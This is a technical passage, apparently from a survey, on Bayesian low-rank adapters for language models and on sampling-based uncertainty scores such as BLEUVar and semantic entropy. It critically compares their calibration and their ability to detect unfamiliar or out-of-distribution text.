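Most of this research uses multiple-choice questions. Researchers take the model's probabilities for the answer letters, discard the rest of the vocabulary and rescale the letters' probabilities to add up to one. This turns the language model into a classifier with two to four classes, which makes calibration easy to measure but does not show how the methods behave on free text.

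### From a Laplace approximation to random masks

The first successful method of this kind was Laplace-LoRA, from *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023). It starts from an adapter that has already finished training and fits a Gaussian around it, with covariance:

$$\Sigma = (F + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

$F$ is the curvature, which measures how sharply the fit to the fine-tuning data worsens as the weights move away from their trained values. $\lambda$ is the prior's precision, the inverse of its variance. Along a direction in weight space with curvature $f$, the posterior variance is $1/(f+\lambda)$. It is small in directions that the data constrain tightly and rises to $1/\lambda$ in directions that the data do not constrain.

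For a new input $x^*$, the method treats the model's raw output scores as a linear function of the adapter weights. The covariance of the scores is then $J\Sigma J^\top$, where $J$ is their gradient with respect to the adapter weights and $\Sigma$ is the posterior covariance of those weights. The variance is high when the gradient points along directions that the fine-tuning data did not constrain, so there is reason to expect models sampled from the posterior to disagree on unfamiliar text. But the size of that variance comes mainly from the prior, so a detector that uses it depends heavily on the scale chosen for the prior.

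On Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, the Laplace step added 2% to 14% to the training time and 1% to 4% to the memory. The overhead is larger at test time, because computing $J$ requires a backward pass through the model for every input. In *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025), Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues could not fit the method in the memory of an 80 GB graphics card for a model with 32 billion weights.

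Training-Free Bayesianization (TFB, 2025) also starts from a finished adapter, but adds Gaussian noise to its weights. It searches for the largest amount of noise that changes the loss on a reference dataset, usually the training set, by no more than a small tolerance. How much the sampled models disagree therefore depends on how much noise can be added before the loss on familiar data changes too much, not directly on how much evidence the data provide about the weights.

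BLoB (Bayesian LoRA by Backpropagation, 2024) instead learns the distribution during fine-tuning. It gives every entry of $A$ a mean and a spread, keeps $B$ as an ordinary matrix, and maximises the ELBO. The previous section's approach gave every weight a distribution, while BLoB does this for only one of the adapter's two matrices. BLoB adds about 40% to the number of trainable parameters.

Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues' own method, ScalaBL, puts the randomness between the two matrices:

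$$W = W_0 + B\,\mathrm{diag}(s)\,A, \qquad s = s_\mu + s_\sigma \odot \epsilon, \quad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

The vector $s$ has one entry per rank dimension. For the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, BLoB draws 32,768 random numbers per sample, while ScalaBL draws eight. On Qwen2.5-7B, ScalaBL adds 912 parameters to an ordinary adapter, while BLoB adds about 1.6 million. ScalaBL still needs a separate run of the model for every sample, so it saves memory but not test time.

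Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, make both $A$ and $B$ random, but control each through a much smaller random matrix $U$, which is 9 by 9 in their main experiments. Learned projections expand $U$ to full size, and the method then adds Gaussian noise:

$$A = T_r\,U\,T_c + \text{noise}$$

$B$ has its own $U$ and projections. A normalizing flow, a learned invertible transformation, lets the distribution of $U$ be non-Gaussian. This adds about 0.42 million parameters to an adapter of 4.48 million and increases training time by 23%.

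DALorRA, from Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, randomly switches whole ranks on and off. The product $BA$ is a sum of $r$ simple matrices, each made from one column $b_j$ of $B$ and one row $a_j$ of $A$:

$$\Delta W = \sum_{j=1}^{r} z_j\, b_j a_j, \qquad z_j \in \{0, 1\}$$

Each $z_j$ has its own learned probability of being 1. The method gets gradients for this probability by using a smooth approximation of $z_j$, as concrete dropout does. At rank 8, each adapted matrix has 256 possible masks. The probabilities add only 520 parameters on Llama-3.1-8B. Learning which ranks to drop gave better results than dropping a fixed number at random.

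### Calibration on familiar and shifted questions

These papers mostly report calibration, and their "out-of-distribution" tests usually measure it under distribution shift. In the standard test, which comes from the Laplace-LoRA paper, researchers fine-tune a model on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary-school science questions, then test it on other school science questions (a small shift) and on university-level exam questions (a large one). The table shows the calibration errors that Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues found with Qwen2.5-7B and Zhang and colleagues found with Llama-3.1-8B. The OpenBookQA columns measure calibration on in-distribution data, and the others measure it under shift.

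| Method | Qwen: OpenBookQA | Qwen: chemistry | Qwen: physics | Llama: OpenBookQA | Llama: chemistry | Llama: physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 0.064 | 0.233 | 0.232 | 0.098 | 0.325 | 0.384 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.066 | 0.237 | 0.216 | 0.098 | 0.309 | 0.331 |
| Ensemble of adapters | 0.050 | 0.195 | 0.173 | 0.082 | 0.189 | 0.268 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.019 | 0.143 | 0.119 | 0.089 | 0.145 | 0.132 |
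| BLoB | 0.022 | 0.162 | 0.169 | 0.034 | 0.148 | 0.123 |
| ScalaBL | 0.024 | 0.169 | 0.163 | – | – | – |
| DALorRA | – | – | – | 0.031 | 0.146 | 0.155 |

The methods designed for adapters are clearly better calibrated under shift than an ordinary adapter, while dropout barely helps. However, every method is worse calibrated on the university questions than on the familiar ones. The differences among the best four methods are hard to interpret because the chemistry and physics sets in the Qwen experiments had only about 100 questions each. With 15 bins, that leaves about seven questions per bin on average, so chance alone can produce a sizeable calibration error.

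Laplace-LoRA does well in this table but is inconsistent elsewhere. On ARC-Challenge, a harder set of school science questions, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's calibration error on ID data from 0.101 to 0.379. In Lin and colleagues' comparison on the same dataset, it lowered Llama 2 7B's error from 0.261 to 0.075.

Lin and colleagues' most striking result for Bayesian-LoRA, their own method, is also about ID calibration. On the small version of Winogrande, a set of two-option fill-in-the-blank questions, calibration error fell from 0.308 to 0.049, compared with 0.128 for temperature scaling of an ordinary adapter. But temperature scaling did better on ARC-Challenge (0.046 against 0.092), and Bayesian-LoRA had the lowest error on only two of the six datasets. Its training also uses label smoothing, which penalises very confident predictions, so some of the gain may not come from the posterior.

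Under distribution shift, Bayesian-LoRA's calibration error on law questions was 0.165, compared with 0.352 for an ordinary adapter and 0.227 for temperature scaling. On engineering questions, its error was 0.204, higher than with temperature scaling (0.161) or Laplace-LoRA (0.128). These tests measure accuracy and calibration, not whether uncertainty separates the law or engineering questions from OpenBookQA.

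### A comparison on equal terms

The papers above use different models and settings, so their results are hard to compare. The Bayesian Adaptation Gym runs Laplace-LoRA, TFB, BLoB, ScalaBL, dropout and ensembles in one framework, with the same rank, training length and number of samples. It does not include Bayesian-LoRA or DALorRA.

On several standard test datasets, fine-tuning hardly changes what the model can do. For example, an ordinary adapter raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge only from 91.2% to 91.8%. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues argue that a Bayesian adapter on such data is mostly a compute-intensive way to calibrate a model that could already answer the questions. Temperature scaling calibrates it about as well. With Qwen3-1.7B on OpenBookQA, the calibration error was 0.105 with an ordinary adapter, 0.042 with temperature scaling, and 0.046 and 0.044 with the Bayesian adapters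 BLoB and ScalaBL.

The same objection applies to the standard shift test. If the adapter learned little from OpenBookQA, accuracy on university physics depends mostly on pretraining, which may have covered the subject well.

Bayesian adapters were better calibrated than ordinary adapters when fine-tuning could improve accuracy and there were few training examples. On the small Winogrande set, for example, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 51.1% to 76.0%. The training sets in this test ranged from 160 to 10,234 questions, and the difference in calibration shrank as the sets grew. This is expected, since a posterior narrows with more data, but it means the benefit may be small for anyone with a large fine-tuning set.

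The Gym's own text shift is a covariate shift between logic circuits drawn in text characters and the equivalent logical formulas. In both formats, the model has to work out whether the output is true. Adapters trained on drawings did well on formulas, but adapters trained on formulas did not do well on drawings, whichever method produced them. So whether a flag would be useful can depend on the direction of the shift, even with the same two datasets.

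Another test adds noise to radiology images and measures predictive entropy on the questions that the model gets wrong. At the highest noise level, entropy was much higher for BLoB, ScalaBL, TFB and Laplace-LoRA than for ordinary adapters. Temperature scaling was again competitive. Higher entropy on wrong answers shows less overconfidence under shift. But a detector also needs entropy to be lower on clean images, which this comparison can't show because it covers only wrong answers on noisy ones.

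The Gym reports no detection AUROC. Its most direct use of disagreement is in active learning, where the model's uncertainty is used to choose which examples to label next. The task is to match a plotted curve to its equation. The program starts with ten labelled examples, then repeatedly retrains the adapter and adds the ten examples with the highest uncertainty. The Bayesian methods choose examples by mutual information and the others by entropy. Every Bayesian method except Laplace-LoRA ended up assigning higher probability to the correct answers, which suggests that mutual information may indicate what the adapter has yet to learn. But the Bayesian methods might have done better on this measure even with the same examples, and all the candidates came from the training distribution.

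### Can Bayesian adapters detect unfamiliar text?

Good calibration doesn't show that a model can detect OOD text, as we saw with the Yelp reviews in the first section. On a task with two possible answers, for example, temperature scaling makes every prediction of an overconfident model less confident but doesn't change how the predictions rank by confidence. If confidence is the OOD score, its AUROC therefore can't change. Yet temperature scaling more than halved the calibration error on Winogrande in Lin and colleagues' comparison. A Bayesian adapter can change the ranking, but a lower calibration error doesn't show that the new ranking is better for detection.

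Direct tests of detection are scarce. Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera (2026), in *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA*, offer some of the few AUROCs, as part of a study of how to choose the prior. They give every entry of the two adapter matrices a Gaussian prior with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each entry of $BA$ is then a sum of $r$ products, with variance:

$$\theta = r\sigma^4$$

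This variance does not include the fixed multiplier that most LoRA software applies to the adapter. To a first approximation, the prior variance of the model's output on input $x$ is $\theta\,\|g(x)\|^2$, where $g(x)$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the full weight matrix. The rank and the prior scale affect this output variance only through $\theta$, so only $\theta$ needs to be estimated.

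The estimate uses the pretrained model's errors on the fine-tuning data. Let $e_n$ be the difference between the correct answer and the pretrained prediction on example $n$. If a single change to the weights would explain the errors on many examples, then for two different examples:

$$\mathbb{E}[e_n e_m] \approx \theta\, \langle g(x_n), g(x_m) \rangle$$

The estimate of $\theta$ rises when examples with similar gradients also have similar errors, since a larger change to the weights is then plausible, and falls towards zero when the errors look unrelated. The method finds the best-fitting $\theta$ over all pairs of examples in one pass through the data, before any fine-tuning and without a validation set.

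Kuśmierczyk and colleagues tested detection on RoBERTa-large, using mutual information as the score. The AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.81 with sentiment tasks as ID data and AG News (news articles) as OOD data, and between 0.83 and 0.90 with AG News as ID data and SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) as OOD data. These results are better than chance, but the baselines are other ways of choosing the prior. The comparison leaves out an ordinary adapter because it has no mutual information, although its plain confidence could have served as a score. Baran and colleagues got 0.97 with plain confidence when they tested a RoBERTa news classifier on IMDB film reviews. Their datasets were different, so this doesn't show that confidence is better, but it does show that an AUROC of 0.90 on news and film reviews is not impressive by itself.

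Dubovik, Marszałek and colleagues (2026) also tested detection in *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces*. Their method freezes both thin matrices and puts the posterior on an $r$ by $r$ matrix between them. At rank 8 this leaves 64 uncertain weights per adapted matrix, few enough to model how they vary together. They fine-tuned on CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, and used film-review sentences and pairs of possible paraphrases as OOD data. Their method separated these from the CoLA sentences better than two baselines, an ordinary adapter and one whose posterior came from a Gaussian fitted to weights visited during training. But the aleatoric part of the uncertainty showed the largest separation. This is puzzling because the epistemic part should have shown the largest separation if disagreement between adapters were the best sign of unfamiliar text.

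An older experiment suggests the opposite. *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors* (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 with a distribution over a subspace of its weights, then compared its uncertainty on English statements from a textbook dataset and on their Samoan translations. The reported AUROCs ranged from 0.62 to 0.95, and epistemic uncertainty separated the two languages more clearly than total uncertainty did. The method worked when the weight samples came from several parallel training runs, each with added noise that moves the weights through the posterior. Samples from one long run gave no improvement in epistemic uncertainty, possibly because a single run stays close to one solution and its samples are too similar. A change of language is also an unusually easy shift to detect.

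Zhang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.821 for DALorRA on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with free-text answers. BLoB reached 0.819, a difference well within the variation between runs. AUROC here measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and the test involves no OOD inputs.

### What the frozen weights leave out

All these posteriors hold $W_0$ fixed, so they represent uncertainty about which adapter fits the fine-tuning task, but not about what the model learned in pretraining. Suppose a bank fine-tunes a model to answer customers' questions, and the model learned an outdated tax rule in pretraining. If no fine-tuning example involves that rule, all the sampled adapters may give the same wrong answer. The mutual information would then be close to zero, as in case (c) of the table in the first section.

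Adapter noise might still change the answer in some samples. But that disagreement would show how sensitive the answer is to changes in the adapter, not how much evidence the pretraining corpus contained about the tax rule. A better approximation of the adapter posterior doesn't solve this, because even the exact posterior is conditional on the frozen weights.

Methods with very few random numbers may also miss some differences between texts. In ScalaBL and DALorRA, $A$ is fixed, so the random part of a layer depends on its input $h$ only through $Ah$, which has eight entries at rank 8. Two texts can produce very different 4,096-dimensional inputs to that layer and still get the same random correction. Other layers may pick up the difference, so detection need not fail. BLoB avoids the problem within a layer because it adds noise to every entry of $A$, so every coordinate of the input matters.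 Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that modelling uncertainty only at the level of ranks may miss uncertainty in individual weights.

A Bayesian adapter can sometimes flag text that pretraining covered poorly. The frozen layers may turn such text into unusual inputs for the adapted layers, and these may fall where the fine-tuning data didn't constrain the adapter. The Samoan result could be an example, since Samoan is rare on the web and the fine-tuning data were in English. But the same mechanism could flag text that is new only to the adapter, such as the film review given to a banking model in the first section, and we can't tell from the score alone which kind of text was flagged.

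Users of closed models can't apply any of these methods themselves, because the methods require either inserting an adapter and sampling its weights or computing gradients. They can only compare repeated answers to the same question or ask the model how confident it is. As Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues point out, such methods can't measure uncertainty in the model's parameters. The provider could run a Bayesian adapter on its own servers and return a disagreement score with each answer, but customers would have to trust the provider's choice of prior and fine-tuning data.

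## Turning disagreement between samples into a score for a text

Mutual information takes little arithmetic for a classifier. With ten sampled versions of the two-class sentiment classifier from the first section, the calculation uses 20 probabilities, and it would use 1,000 if the classifier had 100 classes. A model that writes text has far more possible outputs, so detectors for generated text mostly use other scores.

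### Why sentences are harder than labels

A language model gives a probability for each next token, and the probability of a whole output $y$ of length $L$ is the product of these:

$$p_\omega(y \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} p_\omega(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x)$$

Here $y_{<l}$ stands for the tokens before position $l$. Computing this for one sentence is easy, but entropy sums over every possible sentence. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ possible outputs of 20 tokens, and each additional token multiplies that number by 32,000. Xiao and colleagues consider even approximations of this sum prohibitive for long sequences.

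Malinin and Gales avoided the full sum by drawing a few sentences from their translation ensemble and averaging the log-probabilities to estimate the entropy. The estimate can be noisy, because a few sentences cover almost none of the possible outputs. Another option is to compute mutual information token by token along a single output. Each step is then a classification over the vocabulary, but the result only measures disagreement about how to continue that one sentence.

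A second problem, which a better estimate would not fix, is that different sentences can mean the same thing. Suppose half the sampled models give 99% to "Basically, vegan dishes are there for everyone" and 1% to "Essentially, vegan dishes are available for everyone", and the other half do the reverse. The mutual information is 0.92 bits, the same as when half the sentiment classifiers predicted "positive" and half predicted "negative". The classifiers disagreed about the sentiment, but these models differ only in wording, which would hardly matter to a reader.

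### Three scores for a translation

Xiao and colleagues compare three scores. The simplest, the beam score, needs only the ordinary trained model with dropout off. Beam search builds a translation token by token, keeping a handful of the most probable partial translations, and returns the best complete one. The score is that translation's log-probability divided by a length penalty:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{\log p_{\omega^*}(y \mid x)}{\mathrm{lp}(y)}, \qquad \mathrm{lp}(y) = \left(\frac{5 + |y|}{6}\right)^{0.6}$$

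Here $\omega^*$ is the trained weights and $|y|$ is the length of the translation. A score closer to zero means more confidence. The penalty is meant to offset the drop in probability from each extra token, but it does so only partly. If every token in two translations has probability 0.8, the one with 20 tokens scores −1.90 and the one with 40 tokens scores −2.66.

Sequence probability takes the same translation $y$ but averages its probability over $N$ dropout samples before taking the logarithm:

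$$\mathrm{SP} = \frac{\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_{\omega_i}(y \mid x)\right)}{\mathrm{lp}(y)}$$

Averaging the probability of $y$ over several sampled models doesn't measure their disagreement. If every model gives $y$ the same low probability, perhaps because the sentence has many good translations, the score is as poor as when the models disagree. The average also depends mostly on the samples that give $y$ the highest probability. Two samples with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.001 average about 0.05, so the second model's much lower probability only halves the result.

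Xiao and colleagues' formula has a sum where the average should be. They say they leave out constant factors because these don't change the ranking of sentences. But in sequence probability the missing factor is inside the logarithm, and the length penalty then divides that logarithm. If their code follows the printed formula, short translations get a larger bonus than long ones.

BLEUVar does measure disagreement. It starts from a fact about variance. Variance is usually defined by distances from the mean, and sentences have no mean, but half the average squared distance between two independent draws gives the same number:

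$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \mathbb{E}\big[(y - \mu)^2\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y - y')^2\big]$$

So a distance between two sentences is enough. Xiao and colleagues use one minus BLEU. BLEU is a standard measure of overlap between two texts that counts the short runs of words they share, usually from one to four words long, and it ranges from 0 to 1. Leaving out the constant ½ and averaging over all pairs of $N$ sampled translations gives:

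$$\mathrm{BLEUVar}(x) = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j \neq i}\big(1 - \mathrm{BLEU}(y_i, y_j)\big)^2$$

Each $y_i$ is the translation that beam search finds with a different dropout mask. The sum includes each pair in both orders because BLEU can change when the two sentences swap places.

Two translations with an overlap of 0.9 contribute $(1-0.9)^2 = 0.01$, and two with an overlap of 0.2 contribute $(1-0.2)^2 = 0.64$. The second pair is eight times as far apart but counts 64 times as much. Now take three translations, where the first two overlap by 0.9 and the third overlaps with each of them by 0.2. Treating BLEU as symmetric for simplicity, the score is:

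$$\frac{0.01 + 0.64 + 0.64}{3} = 0.43$$

One odd translation has raised the score from 0.01 to 0.43. With ten samples, one odd translation gives a score of only 0.14, because it belongs to 9 of the 45 pairs. If the ten samples split into two groups of five similar translations, the score is 0.36. If every pair overlaps by only 0.2, it is 0.64.

BLEUVar still counts differences in wording as disagreement, even when the samples mean the same thing. The five sampled translations of the German test sentence "Im Grunde genommen sind vegane Gerichte für alle da" all say that vegan dishes are for everyone. They differ in details, such as "basically" or "essentially", and one misspells "vegan". The sentence scored 3,122 on the scale that Xiao and colleagues use, which runs to about 10,000. A sentence about a pilot project in Nevada got five identical translations and scored 0.

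Beam search can exaggerate the disagreement between sampled models. If two wordings are almost equally probable, at 51% and 49%, a small change in the weights can reverse their order and make beam search return a completely different sentence. The sampled models assign nearly the same probabilities, so the mutual information is close to zero, but BLEUVar is high. BLEUVar therefore measures some aleatoric uncertainty as well as epistemic uncertainty.

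The method shows the user the sampled translation that overlaps most with the others, while the beam score and sequence probability are both paired with the ordinary model's output. In the retention curves below, a higher curve for BLEUVar may therefore come partly from better translations and not only from a better ranking.

### German and Dutch sentences

The German-to-English model in the main experiment trained for 350,000 steps on 4.6 million sentence pairs: 2.4 million from web pages, 1.9 million from the proceedings of the European Parliament and 284,000 from news commentary. On a standard set of 3,000 German news sentences, its translations reached a BLEU of 33 out of 100 against human references. Xiao and colleagues then added 3,000 Dutch sentences from news commentary and scored all 6,000 sentences with ten dropout samples each.

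In histograms of the scores, BLEUVar separated German and Dutch sentences into two distinct groups, much more cleanly than the other two scores did. A perfect detector would discard all the Dutch sentences in the mixed set first, so the half it kept would be translated as well as the German test set alone. On the retention curve, BLEUVar came close to this and beat the other scores by a wide margin. It was also the best of the three at ranking translations within the Dutch set. However, Xiao and colleagues report no AUROC or FPR@95, so the experiment gives no figure for how many Dutch sentences a detector would miss.

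They also checked whether the score was just measuring length. The average BLEUVar by length of the output was:

| Length | 1–10 | 11–20 | 21–30 | 31–40 | 41–50 | 51+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German (ID) | 2,580 | 1,867 | 1,614 | 1,508 | 1,503 | 2,794 |
| Dutch (OOD) | 4,772 | 5,388 | 5,580 | 6,039 | 6,706 | 7,043 |

The paper describes the scale in two ways, which give maximums of 9,000 and 10,000. Under either description, a score of 1,600 would result if every pair of translations overlapped by about 0.6, and a score of 5,600 if every pair overlapped by between 0.2 and 0.25.

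Even the lowest Dutch average is far above the highest German one, so length can't explain the difference between the languages. Within German, the scores are lowest for sentences of 21 to 50 words. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to familiarity, since 54% of the training sentences fall in that range. But BLEU itself may raise the scores of short sentences, because the same small change in wording reduces their overlap much more. Changing the third word of a six-word sentence breaks all three of its four-word runs, while changing a word in the middle of a 30-word sentence breaks only four of 27.

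In a second check, Xiao and colleagues discarded the longest German sentences first instead of the most uncertain ones. When they kept 20% of the sentences, the remaining translations had a BLEU of 29.6, compared with 32.1 for discarding at random and 42.9 for BLEUVar. They conclude that length is worse than random, but when they kept 40%, the two were about equal (32.4 for length and 32.3 for random, with 39.4 for BLEUVar). This check uses only German sentences, so it shows that BLEUVar finds bad translations better than length does, but the table is better evidence about detecting out-of-distribution text.

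### A change of subject matter

The other OOD test changes the domain but keeps the language. Xiao and colleagues trained a new German-to-English model on only the 284,000 pairs of news commentary, then tested it on 3,000 news sentences and 3,000 sentences from the European Parliament. A deployed translator would often encounter this kind of covariate shift, and a language identifier could not detect it. BLEUVar had a much better retention curve than the other two scores on both test sets. The beam score's curve was unstable on the parliamentary sentences.

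This is weaker evidence for OOD detection than it looks. The experiment ranks news sentences and parliamentary sentences separately, so it doesn't show whether BLEUVar is higher on the unfamiliar domain. BLEUVar also had a large advantage on the news sentences, so the change of domain can't be the main reason it did better. The size of the training set is a more likely reason.

### When a single model is enough

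The in-distribution experiments support that explanation. Xiao and colleagues trained an English-to-German model on all 4.6 million pairs and tested it on news. The beam score worked well, and the two dropout scores did slightly worse, even with five times as many samples.

The result changed with less training data. With 50,000 or 100,000 of the same sentence pairs, BLEUVar was substantially better than the beam score and sequence probability. The dropout scores had a smaller advantage on an English-to-Vietnamese model trained on 133,000 pairs from TED talks, mainly when keeping no more than about 20% of the translations. Taking more dropout samples also helped BLEUVar more when training data were scarce.

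BLEUVar was high across the whole test set for the models with small training sets and fell as the training set grew, as epistemic uncertainty should. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a model with little training data hasn't learned a distribution that covers the test set, so even ordinary news is slightly OOD for it. But a poorly trained translator also has many near-ties between candidate words, and these would raise BLEUVar even if the probabilities differed little from one sampled model to the next. The experiments don't separate the two explanations.

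There is little reason to run ten beam searches per sentence when a translator has plenty of training data and familiar inputs. BLEUVar is more useful when the training set is small or the inputs are unfamiliar, like the Dutch ones.

### How much the Dutch test proves

A change of language is an extreme shift, and a small language identifier that needs little compute would catch the Dutch sentences without running the translator. Xiao and colleagues say that they use Dutch only as an extreme example and aren't trying to solve language detection. But a score that works on Dutch may not work on a German contract or text message, which a language identifier would not flag.

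The translations of the Dutch were also visibly broken. The sentence about debtor countries scored 8,617, and its samples contain strings such as "rivalrivalrival" and "bankrbankrbankr". Each sample is garbled differently, so the samples overlap very little. A program that looked for repeated fragments in a single translation would also have caught this one. A detector is more useful when the output is fluent but wrong, because then nothing obvious alerts a reader or triggers a simple filter.

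Fluent errors may also produce less disagreement. If an unfamiliar input leads every sampled model to the same wrong sentence, BLEUVar is zero. This can happen when models copy their input, as the ensemble in Malinin and Gales often did when given French. Identical copies would give such an input the same score as a perfectly familiar one. Whether a foreign language leads to conflicting outputs or copies seems to depend on the translation model and its training data, and the Dutch experiment covers only one model.

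### Grouping answers by meaning

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed in 2023, deals with the problem of wording directly. It samples several answers to the same question from a language model and groups those that mean the same. A second model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, does the grouping. Two answers usually go into one group if each follows from the other. The score is the entropy over the groups:

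$$\mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\log P(c \mid x)$$

$P(c \mid x)$ is the total probability of group $c$, or the share of the sampled answers in it. If a model is asked for Australia's capital ten times and answers Canberra six times and Sydney four times, the semantic entropy is 0.97 bits. If all ten answers name Canberra, it is zero, even if each is phrased differently. The five translations about vegan dishes would probably form one group too, so the sentence would have zero semantic entropy despite its high BLEUVar.

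Semantic entropy uses samples from one model with fixed weights, and they differ only because the program picks tokens at random according to the model's probabilities. In BLEUVar, the variation comes from different dropout masks, and beam search adds no randomness. Semantic entropy therefore measures how widely one model's answers spread over meanings, not disagreement between models. If the question is "Name a moon of Saturn", a well-informed model may name a different moon each time and get a high score. A model can also get a high score out of ignorance, if training left it with no strong preference between answers, and the score doesn't distinguish the two cases.

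Nothing prevents combining the two ideas. One could sample $M$ settings of the weights, draw several answers from each, and group all the answers by meaning. If $P_m(c)$ is the share of model $m$'s answers in group $c$, and $\bar P$ is the average over models, then:

$$I = H[\bar P] - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H[P_m]$$

This is the same mutual information as the classifier's, with meanings in place of labels. If every sampled model spread its answers over Saturn's moons in the same way, $I$ would be close to zero. The score takes a lot of computation, since sampling ten answers from each of ten models means generating 100 texts for one question. With so few answers per model, chance differences between the $P_m$ would also look like disagreement.

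*Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) compared how well semantic entropy and many other scores find poor outputs in question answering, translation and summarisation. The table shows the prediction-rejection ratio for four scores, averaged over two open models with 7 and 12 billion weights and grouped by output length in characters.

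| Output length | Probability of the output | Semantic entropy | Average BLEU overlap | Average entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 3–6 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| 7–24 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| 25–85 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| 86–138 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| 139–210 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| 211–1,000 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.63 |

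The plain probability of the output was best for outputs of a few characters, mostly answers to multiple-choice questions, while comparing samples was much better for long outputs. Output length is correlated with the type of task here, so the table doesn't prove that length itself causes the difference.

Average BLEU overlap is similar to BLEUVar, but it doesn't square the pairwise result, and it compares answers from one fixed model instead of several dropout samples. It did about as well as semantic entropy at most lengths and better on the longest outputs, so grouping answers by meaning had no clear advantage over counting shared words. Average entailment replaces BLEU with the probability that one answer follows from the other. It was the best of the four on outputs longer than six characters. Comparing meanings therefore seems to help, as long as the comparison allows degrees. Grouping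 treats two long answers as either the same or different, even when they agree on nine points out of ten.

The ranking also depends on the measure of quality. On German-to-English translation with the larger model, plain probability had a PRR of 0.50 and average entailment had 0.41 under COMET, a learned score for translations. Under AlignScore, which checks whether the output and the reference agree in content, plain probability had 0.11 and average entailment had 0.31. AlignScore may favour average entailment because both compare meanings. The COMET result resembles what Xiao and colleagues found for familiar text, where a single model's probability was enough.

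None of these figures measure OOD detection, because the experiments score how good the outputs are and don't compare familiar with unfamiliar inputs.

### Disagreement inside the network

All the scores so far compare outputs, but sampled models also differ in their hidden layers. Each run with a new dropout mask gives a slightly different embedding (the vector a layer computes) for the same input. The spread of these embeddings could serve as a score without generating any text. This would save a lot of time on long inputs, because beam search produces the output one token at a time.

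The way spread is measured matters a great deal. In *Out of Distribution Data Detection Using Dropout Bayesian Neural Networks*, Nguyen, Lu and colleagues (2022) first trained a small network with dropout on images of handwritten digits and used images of letters as OOD data. For each image, they took the largest distance between any two of its sampled embeddings. With Euclidean distance, the letters' embeddings were less spread out than the digits', the opposite of what they wanted. When they trained ten times as long, the letters became more spread out, but the two groups still overlapped considerably.

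The reason is the length of the vectors. The squared distance between two embeddings $u$ and $v$ at an angle $\theta$ is:

$$\|u - v\|^2 = \|u\|^2 + \|v\|^2 - 2\,\|u\|\,\|v\|\cos\theta$$

Unfamiliar inputs may have shorter embeddings, because they lack the features that the network learned to detect and so activate fewer units. Suppose a digit has two sampled embeddings of length 10 at an angle of 20 degrees, and a letter has two of length 4 at an angle of 40 degrees. The angle is twice as large for the letter, but the distance between the two embeddings is only 2.7, compared with 3.5 for the digit. The dropout variance formula in the section on random weights also implies that smaller activations vary less, since the variance grows with the squares of the inputs to a layer.

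Cosine distance, $1 - \cos\theta$, ignores length. In this example it is 0.06 for the digit and 0.23 for the letter. When Nguyen, Lu and colleagues switched to it, the letters were more spread out than the digits and the two groups separated better. They also found that Euclidean spread, which takes many runs to compute, added little information beyond the embedding's length. A single run without dropout can measure that length.

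They then tested the idea on text by training a network to tell six languages apart (English, French, German, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish) and using Basque, Finnish, Luganda, Polish, Tongan and Xhosa as OOD languages. Their detector was a second, small classifier that took predictive entropy, mutual information and the highest class probability as inputs, with or without the cosine spread at each layer. For a logistic regression detector trained on 100 Basque texts and 100 familiar ones, adding the spread raised the AUROC on the other five OOD languages from 0.89 to 0.93. The largest gain, from 0.77 to 0.92, was for a random forest trained with Tongan as the OOD language. The average gain across all settings was 0.06.

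These gains are useful, but the detector had two advantages over the other methods in this section. It used labelled examples of unfamiliar text, although as few as ten were nearly enough. Its convolutional network also took single characters as input, and a new language changes a text's characters in ways that are easy to detect.

Catalan is closely related to several of the training languages and Basque to none, so a good score should rate Catalan as less unfamiliar. In their results, the cosine spread differed somewhat between the two languages, but the distributions of mutual information were almost the same. Nguyen, Lu and colleagues attribute part of the lost information to the softmax, the function that turns a network's raw outputs into probabilities. Adding the same constant to every raw output changes the direction of the output vector but not the probabilities, so two runs with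 different raw outputs can still count as being in full agreement.

It isn't settled whether variance is higher for ID or OOD data. Nguyen, Aldea and colleagues (2025) report in *Stochastic Embeddings* that ID data have higher variance in embedding space under random perturbations, and they offer a geometric explanation. This is the opposite of what one would expect if variance measured ignorance, but it matches the Euclidean result for the digits. They use the effect to improve detection, and find that scaling every embedding to length one separates ID from OOD data more clearly.

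A third approach uses the variance of a distribution that the model learns for each embedding, without sampling weights. *Unveiling the Potential of Probabilistic Embeddings in Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) applies this to image models, with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, as ID data and other image sets as OOD data. The variance was an effective OOD score and sometimes did as well as detectors that use class labels. The method resembles Ruffenach's random hidden units and raises the same doubt, that a variance the network computes from the input may not reflect uncertainty about the weights.

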